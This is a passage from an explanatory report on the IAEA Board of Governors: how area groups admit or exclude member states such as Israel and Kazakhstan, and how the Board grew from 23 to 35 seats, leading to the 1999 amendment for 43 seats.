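The two systems also differ in how members can change the quotas. The Charter fixes the number of non-permanent seats on the Security Council, but a General Assembly resolution sets the regional split, and a later resolution could change it. The IAEA's quotas are in Article VI of its Statute, so moving even one seat between areas requires an amendment.

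## How a state gets into a group, and the states left out

The area groups decide which states belong to each area, and the IAEA Secretariat (the Agency's staff) has no role in assigning them. A state applies to a group, whose members normally decide by consensus, so a single objection can keep it out. Mayhew notes that no group has to accept an applicant and that a group's members need not come from its region.

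An arealess state, one that no group has admitted, still votes in the General Conference and pays its contributions, but it has no group to nominate it for an elected seat. According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025), such a state also cannot nominate anyone for the leading posts in the Board and the General Conference, take full part in key committees or join the regional consultations that precede important decisions.

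Members of a group have a reason to refuse newcomers, since each one lengthens the wait for a seat. The Far East has one elected seat of its own. China and Japan always hold designated seats, which left South Korea, Mongolia, the Philippines and Vietnam to share the elected one. If those four took strict turns, each would serve two years in every eight. With two more members, each would serve two years in every twelve. An occasional turn in a floating seat would shorten the wait.

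In Mining Weekly's *Top uranium producer wants to shake up nuclear decision making*, Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation explained that some states do not want to admit strong competitors for a Board seat to their group. The oldest disputes, however, had little to do with competition for seats.

### South Africa

African states kept South Africa out of their group because of apartheid and took it back when apartheid ended. Mayhew quotes Morocco's ambassador, who told the 1996 General Conference that this was "a fine example" for Israel to follow in its relations with its neighbours.

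South Africa was excluded from the group but kept its designated seat for the first twenty years, because the Board, not the group, fills such seats. It therefore represented its area on the Board while the area's other states refused to meet with it. The Board gave the seat to Egypt in 1977. In 1979 the General Conference, meeting in New Delhi, rejected the South African delegation's credentials, which kept South Africa out of that body as well.

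Both sides can cite the case as a precedent. It supports the argument of today's arealess states that belonging to an area is separate from belonging to its group. But it also shows that a group can make admission depend on a state's conduct, and few governments now think the African states were wrong to do so.

### Israel at the IAEA and at the UN

Israel has been a member of the Agency since 1957 and has never belonged to an area group. It regards MESA as its natural group, but MESA includes Iran and several Arab states.

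In 1995 Israel submitted a draft resolution on the composition of the groups. The General Conference did not adopt it, and the Director General reported on its implications the following May. At the 1996 session delegates again failed to agree on a resolution, so the President of the Conference read out a statement negotiated in informal consultations. The statement reaffirmed the sovereign equality of all members and added that this principle required every member to be in one of the areas listed in Article VI. It did not mention Israel, but Iran and Pakistan objected that it was, in substance, the Israeli draft that the Conference had not adopted.

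The statement did not oblige MESA to do anything. In July 1998, during the negotiations on enlarging the Board, Kuwait set out the position of the Agency's Arab members in two letters. The Arab members wanted each area to have the right to decide who could join it. They could accept "any solution" that did not place Israel in MESA before there was a just, comprehensive and permanent peace in the Middle East. The negotiators met much of this demand in paragraph K, which gives an area's members a say over later changes to the area list.

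Israel told the General Conference in September 2024 that MESA had rejected its request to join, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2024). In the same debate, Iran supported admitting states that belong to no area group if they were parties to the NPT and committed to their safeguards obligations. Iran's condition excludes Israel without naming it, because Israel has never joined the NPT. India and Pakistan are already members of MESA but would not meet the condition, because they have not joined the treaty either.

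The Asian group at the UN would not admit Israel, but the Western European and Others group did in May 2000, at first temporarily and only for business in New York. The group extended the arrangement indefinitely in 2004 and later admitted Israel to its meetings in Geneva too. Israel could then stand for elected posts. Its ambassador was elected chair of the General Assembly's legal committee in 2016. Israel also declared itself a candidate for the Security Council for 2019–20, but withdrew in 2018 when it faced Germany and Belgium.

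Israel cannot simply repeat in Vienna its admission to the UN's Western European and Others Group. That group already had members far from Europe, so adding Israel did not look odd. At the IAEA, Western Europe is an area of its own, with no "others". It could still admit Israel despite geography, because a group can admit whom it likes. But all its members would have to agree, and they would have to share four elected seats with one more state.

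### Kazakhstan and the list of seventeen

Kazakhstan joined the Agency in 1994. It is the world's largest uranium producer and hosts a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA keeps for states whose fuel supply fails. It has tried to join the Eastern European, MESA and Far East groups, and has pursued the Far East group since 2009.

From 2021 Kazakhstan presented its own grievance as a general one. It raised the sovereign equality of members at session after session of the Board and the General Conference, and it asked all eight groups who their members were. From their answers it drew up the first list of "arealess" states, those that belonged to no group. The list had seventeen states, about a tenth of the membership. The Agency circulated it on 10 August 2023 in *Communication dated 8 August 2023 received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2023). Nobody had published a count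 before then, and Russia said it had repeatedly asked the Secretariat for a list of the groups' members.

Kazakhstan then proposed a resolution, GC(67)/RES/15, which the General Conference adopted on 29 September 2023 by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions. The text (IAEA, 2023) encouraged the groups to show "appropriate flexibility" about new members but did not require them to admit any. It welcomed a Group of Friends of Arealess States, an informal body chaired by Slovenia that was to look for places for the seventeen states. It also called on all members to accept the 1999 amendment.

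Support was broad. The Astana Times counted 56 co-sponsors, including China, the United States and every member of the European Union. Iran put forward three changes, and the IAEA's *Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2023) gives the votes on each:

| Iran's proposed change | In favour | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say only that "some" members are not yet in a group | 3 | 86 | 24 |
| Recognise the groups' discretion to decide case by case | 3 | 84 | 26 |
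| Delete the paragraph on the Group of Friends | 2 | 83 | 26 |

Many delegations objected mainly to late amendments to a text that Kazakhstan had negotiated for months, so the defeat of the second change was probably not a rejection of the groups' discretion. Ireland, which opposed the changes, suggested that Iran join the consensus and put on record its view that the resolution did not undermine the groups' discretion. Pakistan, which abstained on the resolution because it wanted consensus, also insisted that each group would decide on each applicant.

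Syria, which voted against, said that it agreed with the content but that only the entry into force of the 1999 amendment would give the seventeen states equality. India disagreed, noting that MESA had admitted Oman in 2010 without any amendment. India was right that a group can admit a state without one, but the amendment would matter for states whose group is unwilling to admit them.

### Do the groups have a right to choose?

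The Statute refers to areas and never to regional groups. Kazakhstan argues from this wording that every state must belong to an area, because every state is located somewhere. In 2024 it argued that the groups have no basis for setting conditions, since the Statute contains no procedure for admission to a group. Tajikistan added that the Statute makes any member eligible for election and that it might nominate itself.

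Both also relied on Article IV.C of the IAEA Statute, which bases the Agency on "the sovereign equality of all its members". The clause cannot mean that all members have an equal chance of a seat, because the same Statute reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology and gives the areas unequal quotas. The clause also does not entitle a state to any particular group.

The clause better supports a narrower claim, that every member should at least be able to stand for election, since it refers to ensuring "to all of them the rights and benefits resulting from membership". The General Conference needs a two-thirds vote to suspend a member's rights for misconduct, but one objection within a group, with no reason given, can deny a state its route to the Board indefinitely.

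The groups' defenders make both legal and practical arguments. Iran argued that the groups may set criteria and conditions for their own enlargement "in accordance with the Statute", but this is hard to accept because the Statute does not mention the groups. A stronger argument is that the groups are voluntary associations, and states that have to agree on candidates need some say over whom they work with. Argentina, which was sympathetic to the states without an area, warned against damaging a system that had let the General Conference fill that year's vacancies quickly and easily. It said elections would take far more time and resources if states regularly stood for election without a group.

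These points justify letting a group choose its members, but not making membership a condition of election. The dispute arises because the General Conference in practice elects only candidates the groups propose. It could end that practice by voting for a state that no group has proposed, without changing the groups.

It is uncertain whether the Statute would allow this. Mayhew describes states that belong to no area as ineligible under Article VI.A.2, and the chairman of the Board took the same view in 1997. Kazakhstan's reading fits the text better, since the article allots seats to areas. But the delegates would still have to decide which area's seat a candidate could fill, which is obvious for Tonga but not for Kazakhstan, which has applied to three different groups.

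### How Kazakhstan got in

In 2024 the Group of Friends agreed on principles and criteria for admission, and the states without an area began to apply. MESA admitted Bahrain and Nepal that June, and SEAP admitted Brunei Darussalam the same year. The Eastern European group did not approve applications from Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Russia, a member of that group, complained that some of the states blocking them, which it did not name, had themselves applied after the collapse of the Soviet Union and met no opposition. If any of those states belonged to the European Union, they had co-sponsored admission to the other groups while refusing it in their own.

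Kazakhstan had also applied to the Far East group on 10 May 2024. Four months later the group's chair, Mongolia, replied that it was still considering the application. At that September's General Conference, Kazakhstan suggested that the arealess states take the matter to the International Court of Justice, reserved the right to suspend its voluntary contributions, and said it might stand for the Board without a group.

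In June 2025 Kazakhstan published its account of the delay, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025). Kazakhstan said it had written support from China, Japan, Mongolia and Vietnam. It also said that the Philippines had expressed support in 2021 but had done nothing since, and that South Korea had backed the application in two joint statements by the Kazakh and South Korean presidents. The second statement, from June 2024, required that Kazakhstan's entry not affect South Korea's status on the Board or its related interests.

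Kazakhstan accused South Korea of failing to honour these commitments. This is only Kazakhstan's account, but the condition it quotes is revealing. South Korea was in its second consecutive term on the Board and had more to lose from another strong candidate than the group's smaller members did. It was also among the most active supporters of a general solution for the arealess states.

Just before the General Conference of September 2025, Kazakhstan carried out its threat to enter the race against the Philippines. Some members feared that the contest would disrupt the whole session. Diplomats negotiated an agreement, much of it on the floor of the plenary hall. The Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan under a silence procedure, making them members unless somebody objected before the Board met in November.

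On 19 September the General Conference elected the Philippines by acclamation. The Philippine announcement, *Philippines Elected to International Nuclear Body* (2025), called the country its region's consensus nominee after an "intense election campaign". Kazakhstan's admission became official on 21 November, after sixteen years of trying.

The threat of a vote seems to have achieved what written support and a resolution had not. Kazakhstan could reasonably hope to do well in an open contest, because 99 delegations had endorsed its complaint two years earlier, although some of them would surely have preferred the Philippines. Even a defeat would have set a precedent for candidates without a group, so the existing members had something to lose by refusing for the first time. Few of the remaining states without an area could apply the same pressure. Palau or Vanuatu would find it much harder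 to run a worldwide campaign, and their contributions are too small for a threat to withhold them to carry much weight.

### From seventeen to twelve

Five states have left the list of states without an area since 2023. The Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts* names them as Bahrain, Brunei Darussalam, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Nepal. Speaking for the SEAP group in March 2026, Australia put the number of states without an area at twelve (Australian Embassy, Vienna, *Restoration of Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States*, 2026). Mayhew still counted twelve in September 2026, the month of that year's General Conference.

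Kyrgyzstan's position is less clear, but it is almost certainly still outside a group. Although the deal of September 2025 covered it as well, Mayhew reports the deal and mentions only Kazakhstan's admission. The Philippines, as chair of the Far East group, listed eight members in *Philippines Champions the Restoration of Sovereign Equality among Members States* (2025), and Kyrgyzstan is not one of them. The count also works only if Kyrgyzstan was not admitted, because seventeen less the five named states is twelve, and a sixth admission would have left eleven.

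Kazakhstan had reportedly asked to be put on a separate ballot from Kyrgyzstan. Mayhew suggests that this would have forced any opponent to reject Kazakhstan specifically and fairly publicly. It would also have let a member object to Kyrgyzstan without opposing Kazakhstan. There is no public record of who, if anyone, objected. Kyrgyzstan has since won a seat on the Security Council, but it still has no group through which to seek one on the IAEA Board.

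The Group of Friends had already proposed a place for each of the seventeen in an informal paper, written under Slovenia's chairmanship:

| Proposed area | Since admitted to a group | Still arealess |
|---|---|---|
| SEAP | Brunei Darussalam | Fiji, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga, Vanuatu |
| Far East | Cambodia | Kyrgyzstan, Laos |
| MESA | Bahrain, Nepal | Tajikistan, Turkmenistan |
| Eastern Europe | Kazakhstan (to the Far East) | Uzbekistan |
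| Western Europe | – | Israel |

Mayhew writes that the proposal has not gained much support. Four of the five admissions nevertheless match it, though in most of those cases the state's location left little doubt about its area. The proposal is least convincing for Central Asia, whose five states it divides among three areas. It would have put Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe, whose group had not approved its application.

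The six Pacific island states are the largest bloc still outside the regional groups. SEAP has said it is open to "well-founded applications", and Fiji's location in the Pacific is not in dispute. But the group has only one elected seat of its own, and with six more members, each member would wait much longer for a turn.

If the groups must accept a complete set of placements as a whole, a state that objects to one name can hold up all the others. Iran said in 2023 that it would consider applications one at a time, but not a list that had to be accepted or rejected as a whole. If states are admitted one at a time, however, the uncontroversial ones get in, and those left behind, Israel above all, lose the allies who had the same complaint.

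### Making a group pay for silence

In November 2024, the Group of Friends, chaired by Argentina, suggested another approach. A regional group that had not answered an arealess state's application would give up, once, its right to nominate a candidate for one of its elected seats. An arealess state could then take that seat without the group having to recognise it as a member.

The idea was sensible in one respect. It separated the seat from membership of the group, and membership is where the arealess states have their strongest complaint. It would also have given groups a reason to reply to applications, which at the time they could put off for years without consequence.

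The proposed penalty applied only to groups that gave no answer, so a group could have avoided it by refusing the applicant, as MESA did with Israel. The penalty would also have fallen on whichever member was next in the rotation, even if that member had supported the applicant. The Statute gives nobody the power to stop a group from nominating, so the plan needed the consent of the groups it was meant to discipline. According to Mayhew, the plan has made no more progress than the list of placements.

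Admission to a group does not guarantee a seat on the Board. A state without an area that joins a group becomes one of the members waiting for a seat, and the group still decides the order in which they serve. None of the five states admitted since 2023 is on the Board that took office in September 2026. The Bahamas told the General Conference in 2024 that Caribbean countries made up more than a third of the Latin American group and that none of them had ever served on the Board.

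### A treaty that names the states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, avoids the problem of admission by listing each region's states in an annex. The treaty would ban all nuclear explosions and set up an organisation with a 51-member Executive Council. Article II divides the seats among six regions, with seven for the Middle East and South Asia. Annex 1 places Israel in that region, along with Iran, the region's Arab states and all five Central Asian states.

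Under these rules, no region can keep a state out. The members of the organisation can add a state to the annex by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, but they need consensus for any other change. So once Israel had joined the treaty, its neighbours could not move it to another region against its will.

The treaty also limits a region's power to pass over its own members. One seat in each region goes automatically to the party that has waited longest, with ties settled by English alphabetical order. Even a state that its neighbours would never elect would get a turn if it had ratified the treaty. At the IAEA, a state admitted to a group has no such protection.

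The annex has not led the states of the region to work together. When Iran signed the treaty in 1996, it objected to Israel's inclusion in the region and warned that confrontation there would make the Council very difficult to form. Israel has signed but not ratified, and its stated concerns include its status in the region and in the treaty's governing bodies. Filling the region's other six seats would require some agreement, which the annex cannot create, among states that do not recognise one another.

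The arrangement is untested because the treaty is not in force and the Executive Council does not yet exist. The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states, including Israel and Iran, have ratified it. Neither has done so, but seven other states, including the United States, China and Russia, are also holding it up. The dispute over the region can therefore explain only a small part of the delay.

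## How the Board grew to 35 seats and how 43 were agreed

States have argued about the size of the Board for even longer than about who belongs to which group. The Board began with 23 members in 1957 and reached its present 35 through three amendments to Article VI:

| Approved | In force | Time between | Board members | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1961 | 31 January 1963 | 1 year 4 months | 23 to 25 | Guaranteed seats for Latin America and for Africa and the Middle East |
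| Autumn 1970 | 1 June 1973 | 2 years 8 months | 25 to 34 | More seats of both kinds, and Africa an area of its own |
| 27 September 1984 | 28 December 1989 | 5 years 3 months | 34 to 35 | A designated seat for China |

Sources differ on when the first and last of these amendments entered into force. Mayhew dates the first to 20 February 1963, which is the date of an IAEA circular about it, and the last to 1990. The IAEA's *Statute* page gives 31 January 1963 and 28 December 1989. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1963) confirms the January date. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* bases the December date on notice from the United States, the depositary.

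### The understanding that failed in 1957

Ten of the Board's first 23 members held elected seats. Every area except North America had one of these seats, and the other three were open to any area. According to South Africa, whose account Mayhew quotes, the states that drafted the Statute had an unwritten understanding that two of those three would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area.

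At the first election, in 1957, Egypt took the seat reserved for Africa and the Middle East. Morocco stood for one of the three open seats but lost to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey. Latin America therefore got what the understanding had promised it, but Africa and the Middle East did not. South Africa conceded that not every government had committed itself to the understanding. The twelve states that had drafted the Statute could not bind the rest of the General Conference.

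In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to draft an amendment that would improve the representation of Africa and the Middle East. South Africa proposed two more elected seats. Argentina feared that this would lose Latin America one of its seats, and suggested two more designated seats instead, one for each area. The Soviet Union wanted a new allocation, with equal thirds for socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. Iraq and Mexico then reworked the South African plan into a text that gave both areas three guaranteed elected seats. Every Board member except Argentina supported it, though Canada did so "without enthusiasm".

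The General Conference approved the amendment by acclamation in October 1961 but again failed to elect an African candidate at the same session. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the United Kingdom persuaded the Board to invite two states from the area to take part in its meetings without a vote. Ghana and Tunisia accepted, although some governors objected that this was second-class membership. The 1962 session elected no African state either. Relying on goodwill had failed for several years, and the problem ended only when the quota took effect. The Board of September 1963 included Congo, Morocco and Iran as elected members for the area.

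Governments accepted the 1961 amendment quickly. Finland was first, less than four weeks after the vote, and Spain's acceptance, the 53rd, brought the amendment into force. The United Nations Treaty Series lists the Soviet Union among the states that accepted, although it had wanted a different Board. The list runs to May 1963 and does not include Argentina or Mexico, although Mexico had helped to write the text.

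### The vote of 1970

The NPT of 1968 was about to give the Agency far more inspection work. That year, a conference of states without nuclear weapons asked for a Board with a broader range of developing countries, and the General Conference told the Board to review Article VI. Singapore's delegate compared the article to a hornets' nest and hoped members would agree on a version flexible enough not to need changing again soon.

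By February 1970 a committee of the whole Board had eight proposals and no agreement. The two main proposals came from opposite sides of the Cold War. One grew out of an Italian proposal and had support from Western, Latin American and some African states. It provided for a Board of 34 members, raising the number of states designated as the world's most advanced from five to nine and the number of elected seats from 12 to 22. It also abolished a separate category of three designated seats, two for producers of uranium and other source materials and one for a supplier of technical assistance.

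The Soviet Union preferred a Board of 31. It argued that developing countries would have proportionately more weight on a smaller Board, and warned that upsetting the political balance could discourage states from joining the NPT. Its ally Czechoslovakia was more direct, complaining that the other text gave Western Europe too many permanent seats. West Germany and Italy held designated seats by 1973, so the complaint had some basis.

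Pakistan and Mexico also submitted texts, as did Lebanon and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) jointly. In July 1970 the Board passed all five texts to the General Conference without recommending any, although 20 of its 25 members had spoken for the 34-member plan and only three for the Soviet one. The General Conference approved the larger Board by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions, exceeding the 42 votes needed for a two-thirds majority of the states voting yes or no.

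The members tried for more than a year to reach consensus before settling the matter by majority vote, a method they never used again to decide the size of the Board.

### A seat for China

China joined the Agency in 1984, and its nuclear programme gave it a strong claim to a designated seat. In June the Board unanimously recommended, without discussion, raising the number of states designated as most advanced from nine to ten. The General Conference approved the change in September. No other state lost its seat and the elected seats were unaffected, so states had little reason to object.

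Although the amendment took more than five years to enter into force, China sat on the Board as a designated member from 1984. Mayhew does not explain how this was possible, but the old wording seems to have allowed it because it did not fix the total number of designated seats. The Board designated the most advanced states (then nine) and, as it does now, added one member for each area that had none of them.

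A table that Argentina drew up in 1987, reproduced in the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole*, shows thirteen designated members: four from Western Europe, two from North America, China and one other from the Far East, and one from each of the other five areas. An area could gain only one member through the additional designations, and only if it had none among the nine. The four West Europeans, the two North Americans, Japan and China must therefore all have been among the nine. The ninth was presumably the Soviet Union, which left one additional designation each for Latin America, Africa, MESA and SEAP.

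If this reconstruction is right, the Board could seat China by treating India as the most advanced state in its area instead of one of the nine most advanced in the world. The amendment then made room for India among the ten most advanced without changing the size of the Board. This reconstruction would also help explain why governments took so long to accept the amendment, since China already had its seat.

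### The case for Africa and MESA

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for MESA. The Board would have grown from 34 members to 39. The sponsors argued mainly from arithmetic:

| Area | Members, of 109 | Share of members | Share of Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 25 | 23% | 15% |
| MESA | 16 | 15% | 10% |

States in these two areas also waited longer between turns on the Board, an average of over nine years by Pakistan's calculation. The proposal would have nearly closed the gap, giving Africa eight of the 39 seats, or 21%, not counting a floating seat.

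The objections came mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The British doubted that a larger Board could work efficiently, or that many states wanted the burden of membership. The United States said that technical advancement and financial support for the Agency should count as well as geography. Bangladesh replied that this was a new definition of equitable geographical distribution. Niger pointed out that Africa and MESA included some of the main producers of uranium, so the American argument did not work entirely against those regions. Canada maintained in 1978 that nobody had yet shown why the Board needed to be more representative.

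Other governments were sympathetic but feared that every area would then ask for more. The sponsors cut their request to one seat for each of the two areas but still could not get consensus. In 1980 the chairman of the Board found that some governments supported the original request, some supported the reduced one, some wanted to rethink the whole article and some were undecided. By 1981 the United States was saying openly that the Board did not need to grow. Each year the General Conference asked for more consultations.

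Western states probably resisted enlargement to protect their veto as well as the Board's efficiency. In 1985 Belgium told the Board that no plan would succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third", the share of votes a group needs to stop decisions that require a two-thirds majority, such as the amount of the budget. A table in the IAEA's working papers of 1987 gave the Western group 12 of the 35 seats, or 34.3%. If all 12 opposed a proposal, the other 23 members fell just short of two thirds. On a Board of 36 with the same 12 Western seats, the other 24 members would have made up exactly two thirds. On this count, even the reduced request of 1978, which would have enlarged the Board of that time to 36, could have ended the West's veto.

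Senegal reminded delegates in 1978 that the 1970 amendment had passed by a vote, not by consensus. The sponsors could have sought a vote on their own proposal, but they never did. They would have needed a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and then acceptance by about 73 of the 109 members. The West had sided with the developing countries that wanted more seats in 1970, but not in 1977.

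In 1983 Egypt also argued that the share of members on the Board had declined steadily, from 23 of 60 in 1957 to 25 of 75 in 1963 and 34 of 103 in 1973. On its own figures, however, the share fell from 38% to 33% by 1963 and then stayed there until 1973. The argument became stronger later, as the Agency gained members while the Board stayed the same size.

### Spain's formula

In 1982 Spain proposed to stop negotiating over individual seats and calculate them from the number of members. The IAEA reproduced the text the following year. For designated seats, which would go to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, each area would have a maximum:

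maximum = 1 + (members in the area ÷ a common factor)

The Board would choose the factor, which had to be at least four and the same for every area. Spain proposed calculating the elected seats by a similar division. It expected about 20 designated members in 1983, 23 by 1987 and a Board of roughly 43 members.

The formula was attractive because the Board would grow with the Agency without further amendments to the Statute. The Board could also slow that growth by choosing a larger factor. But the formula helped some areas far more than others. Western Europe had 23 members in 1987. With a factor of four, its maximum would have been 1 + 23 ÷ 4, or 6.75, which rounds to seven designated seats instead of four. Africa's 27 members would have given it a maximum of about eight, but only South Africa had a nuclear power station, so Africa could not have filled the other places. Spain, which had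 several reactors but no designated seat, would clearly have benefited.

Most developing countries ignored the plan and kept asking for the five seats. Zambia complained that correcting a simple imbalance had turned into revising the whole article. In 1985 Spain replaced the formula with fixed numbers for a Board of 44, and in 1986 it joined Belgium and Sweden in sponsoring an Italian proposal for a Board of the same size. Chile feared that Spain's version would reduce Latin America's share, and the Soviet Union saw no need for such a radical change.

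Under the Italian plan, Africa would gain three elected seats and Western Europe would have seven designated seats. The Western group would hold 15 of the 44 seats (34.1%), just enough to keep its blocking third.

The United States responded in a 1987 paper that enlarging the Board would require the chairman to consult nearly a third more members and make consensus harder to reach, so the Board would vote more often. It also argued that blocs would do more of the bargaining and that the Board might begin to act like a legislature at the expense of the General Conference. Italy and its partners replied that the Board already had the powers of a policymaking body, and that including more of the interested states would make agreement easier. Neither side had much evidence. However, the 1987 working group still described the Board as traditionally deciding by consensus, even though it had grown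 by nine seats in 1973, which counts somewhat against the American prediction.

Argentina suggested a simpler calculation to the same group. The Board would include at most a third of the Agency's members, which then meant 38 seats, and designated members would hold about 40% of them. Argentina would have merged the eight areas into six. Each area would get about one elected seat for every four of its members without a designated seat. No area could hold a majority of the designated seats or lose any of the seats it had. The group discussed this and the other proposals at six meetings but made no recommendation.

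### Six ways of sharing out the seats

A second working group, under Brazil's chairmanship, tried a more analytical approach in 1988. It worked out how the seats would fall if areas received them in proportion to one of six quantities:

- the number of member states
- population
- the level of nuclear power development
- nuclear research capability
- production of source material
- financial contributions to the Agency

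The group's report concluded that looking for a single ideal measure was futile. The six measures favour different areas. Counting states helps Africa, and counting people helps the areas that contain India and China. Nuclear power and financial contributions favour North America, Western Europe and Japan, while source material favours uranium producers such as Australia, Canada and Niger. Combining the measures would have required members to agree on weights, which they later failed to do for the designation criteria.

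The exercise could show what each principle implied, but members disagreed about the principles themselves. Some thought the Board should represent states, while others thought it should represent nuclear expertise or money. The Philippines questioned whether designated seats could be justified at all.

The General Conference responded by asking for another working group, according to the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1988). The only practical result was that the Board opened its committees on technical assistance and on the budget to states not on the Board. It could do this on its own authority, without amending the Statute.

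### From a formula to a package

By early 1995 the Agency had 124 members, and member states were making new proposals to enlarge the Board. Some of them, calling themselves the Sherry Group, argued that keeping the 1957 ratio of seats to members would require a Board of 50. They proposed 45 seats, later reduced to 42, and wanted the five UN regional groups to replace the eight areas. Morocco also proposed 45 seats but would have kept the eight areas. The African group wanted the Board to include at least a third of the membership.

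At a meeting in May 1995, 48 states discussed the options. The IAEA reported that sixteen supported enlargement but were divided among three plans. Seven supported the Sherry Group's plan, four preferred six more designated seats, and five wanted a floating designated seat and two more seats for the world's most advanced states, meant for South Korea and Ukraine. Another sixteen opposed any change, and the remaining sixteen expressed no view. The opponents argued that the Board worked well, that its size compared favourably with that of other UN bodies, and that states without a seat could already take part in meetings.

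By 1997 members were negotiating separately over the size of the Board, the criteria for designation and which states belonged to which area, and had agreed on none of them. The Board's chairman, Peter Walker of Canada, combined the three issues in one package, in which a state might accept a part it disliked for the sake of another. His plan would have given the Board 41 members by adding four designated seats and two elected ones.

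Walker's list of states by area put Israel in MESA. To make this easier to accept, he suggested that Israel tell the Board that it intended to work within MESA and expected equal treatment there. According to the IAEA's record, the Board would take this statement as an undertaking not to seek a seat for four years after the package took effect. This would have postponed Israel's turn on the Board, but it did not address the Arab states' main concern, which was Israel's membership of the group.

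The African group responded with its own proposal for 42 seats, including a second designated seat for Africa, and Morocco's proposal for 45 was still under consideration. The 1997 General Conference welcomed all three proposals without choosing among them. Combining the issues had given every state something to gain, but it also forced any state that opposed one element to resist the whole package.

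### How paragraph K took shape

Japan's 1998 proposal kept a Board of 41 but did not attach a list. The General Conference could approve the amendment and governments could start accepting it at once, while the members worked out the list. Under a new paragraph K, the enlargement would take effect only when the members had agreed on one. They then argued over how large a majority the list would need.

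The chairman for 1998–99, Miroslav Gregorič of Slovenia, proposed a higher threshold in May 1999. After hearing the reactions, he formally submitted a further revision on Slovenia's behalf in June, and the General Conference adopted that version:

| | Japan, 1998 | Chairman's draft, May 1999 | Slovenia, June 1999 (adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority for the first list, in both the Board and the General Conference | Two thirds | 90% | 90% |
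| Majority for later changes, in both bodies | Two thirds | 90% | 90% |
| Further consent needed for a later change | The state concerned | None | Consensus in every area affected |

All the percentages refer to members present and voting. Gregorič estimated in a note that four votes on a Board of 35, or about ten in the General Conference, could block a list under the 90% requirement. The 1970 amendment received more than two thirds of the vote, with 54 in favour and 9 against, but would have failed a 90% test.

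Under Japan's text, two thirds of the voting members could have put Israel in MESA over the Arab states' objections, and nobody could then have moved it without its consent. The 90% rule gave the Arab states a good chance of stopping a list that put Israel there before it took effect, because they could easily gather ten votes in the General Conference. The requirement of consensus in the affected areas also protected them against a later attempt to add Israel to MESA if the first list left it out.

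Letters in the IAEA's report of September 1999 set out what the parties wanted:

| Party | Position on the list | Additional seats |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Preferred Japan's text as the fairest, but accepted Slovenia's | No figure given |
| Arab ambassadors | Accepted Slovenia's text, with reservations from two heads of mission | At least seven |
| MESA group | First asked for consensus in the affected areas on the initial list too, then accepted Slovenia's text, with reservations from Iran and two others | Eight |
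| Iraq | Wanted the unanimous approval of an area's members for its initial list | No figure given |
| Syria | Rejected 90% and wanted two thirds of all member states, with wording that left the groups mainly responsible for their own composition | In favour, no figure given |

MESA also asked for an assurance that Israel would join the group only after a successful end to the Middle East peace process, but Paragraph K contains no such condition. Iraq's preference for unanimity over consensus mattered because unanimity requires every member to agree, while consensus requires only that nobody objects.

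Syria called the 90% threshold an unacceptable precedent, although it would have made it easier for Syria and its allies to block a list. Syria wanted the Statute to say instead that the groups were responsible for their own composition. MESA could then have claimed a legal right to refuse Israel, regardless of how other areas voted.

Israel gave up the explicit right to refuse a move, but it may have kept some of that protection. If the first list placed it in an area, a later change would need consensus among that area's members, including Israel, so it could object to its own removal. It could not insist on a place in MESA from the start under any of these versions.

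### Eight more seats

By September 1999 the Board strongly supported Slovenia's version of paragraph K, but still disagreed about how many seats to add. Some members questioned the value of any enlargement and would accept six more seats at most. Many others wanted eight. The Board made its support for paragraph K conditional on agreement on the number of seats. It sent the General Conference four draft resolutions, from the chairman, Pakistan, Slovakia and Morocco.

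All four drafts provided for 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. The chairman's and Morocco's drafts assigned 22 of the elected seats to single areas and left three floating, while Pakistan's and Slovakia's assigned 23 and left two floating. The drafts differed over which areas would share the floating seats. For example, the chairman's left the Far East without an elected seat of its own, while Pakistan's would have opened two floating seats to Latin America, Western Europe and MESA. The European Union had insisted on six additional seats but agreed to eight at the General Conference. Delegates settled the distribution in consultations outside the plenary.

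The General Conference approved the amendment on 1 October 1999. Mayhew describes the vote as nearly unanimous, but the IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1999) shows no vote count. Just after Iran, Syria and Iraq put on record their objections to paragraph K, the President said he took it that delegates wished to adopt the text, and no delegate intervened.

Latin American states joined the consensus but were unhappy with their share of the new seats. Chile protested that the President had taken up a proposal that the region had already rejected in the Board, and that the negotiations had lacked transparency. To settle one remaining point, the President read out a statement giving Latin America the first turn in a floating seat shared by two areas.

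Iran objected mainly to the order of events, warning that paragraph K would block the entire enlargement if the members failed to agree on a list. It suggested inserting the word "then", so that acceptance by two thirds of the members would come before confirmation of the list. That would have clarified the sequence but hardly removed the obstacle, because the enlargement would still have depended on the list. Syria's suggestion to split the sentence in two was more effective, because the new seats would then have taken effect after the necessary acceptances and the list would have been a separate task. The General Conference adopted paragraph K without either change.

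## What a 43-seat Board would change

The 1999 amendment would replace paragraph A of Article VI. The outgoing Board would designate 18 members instead of 13, and the General Conference would elect 25 instead of 22.

### Seats by area

The amended Article VI in the IAEA's resolution fixes the number of designated seats for every area, from one for South East Asia and the Pacific to four for Western Europe, whereas the present article sets no quotas for these seats.

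Of the 25 elected seats, 22 would each belong to a single area. Western Europe, Eastern Europe and MESA would share two floating seats, and Latin America and Eastern Europe would take turns in a third.

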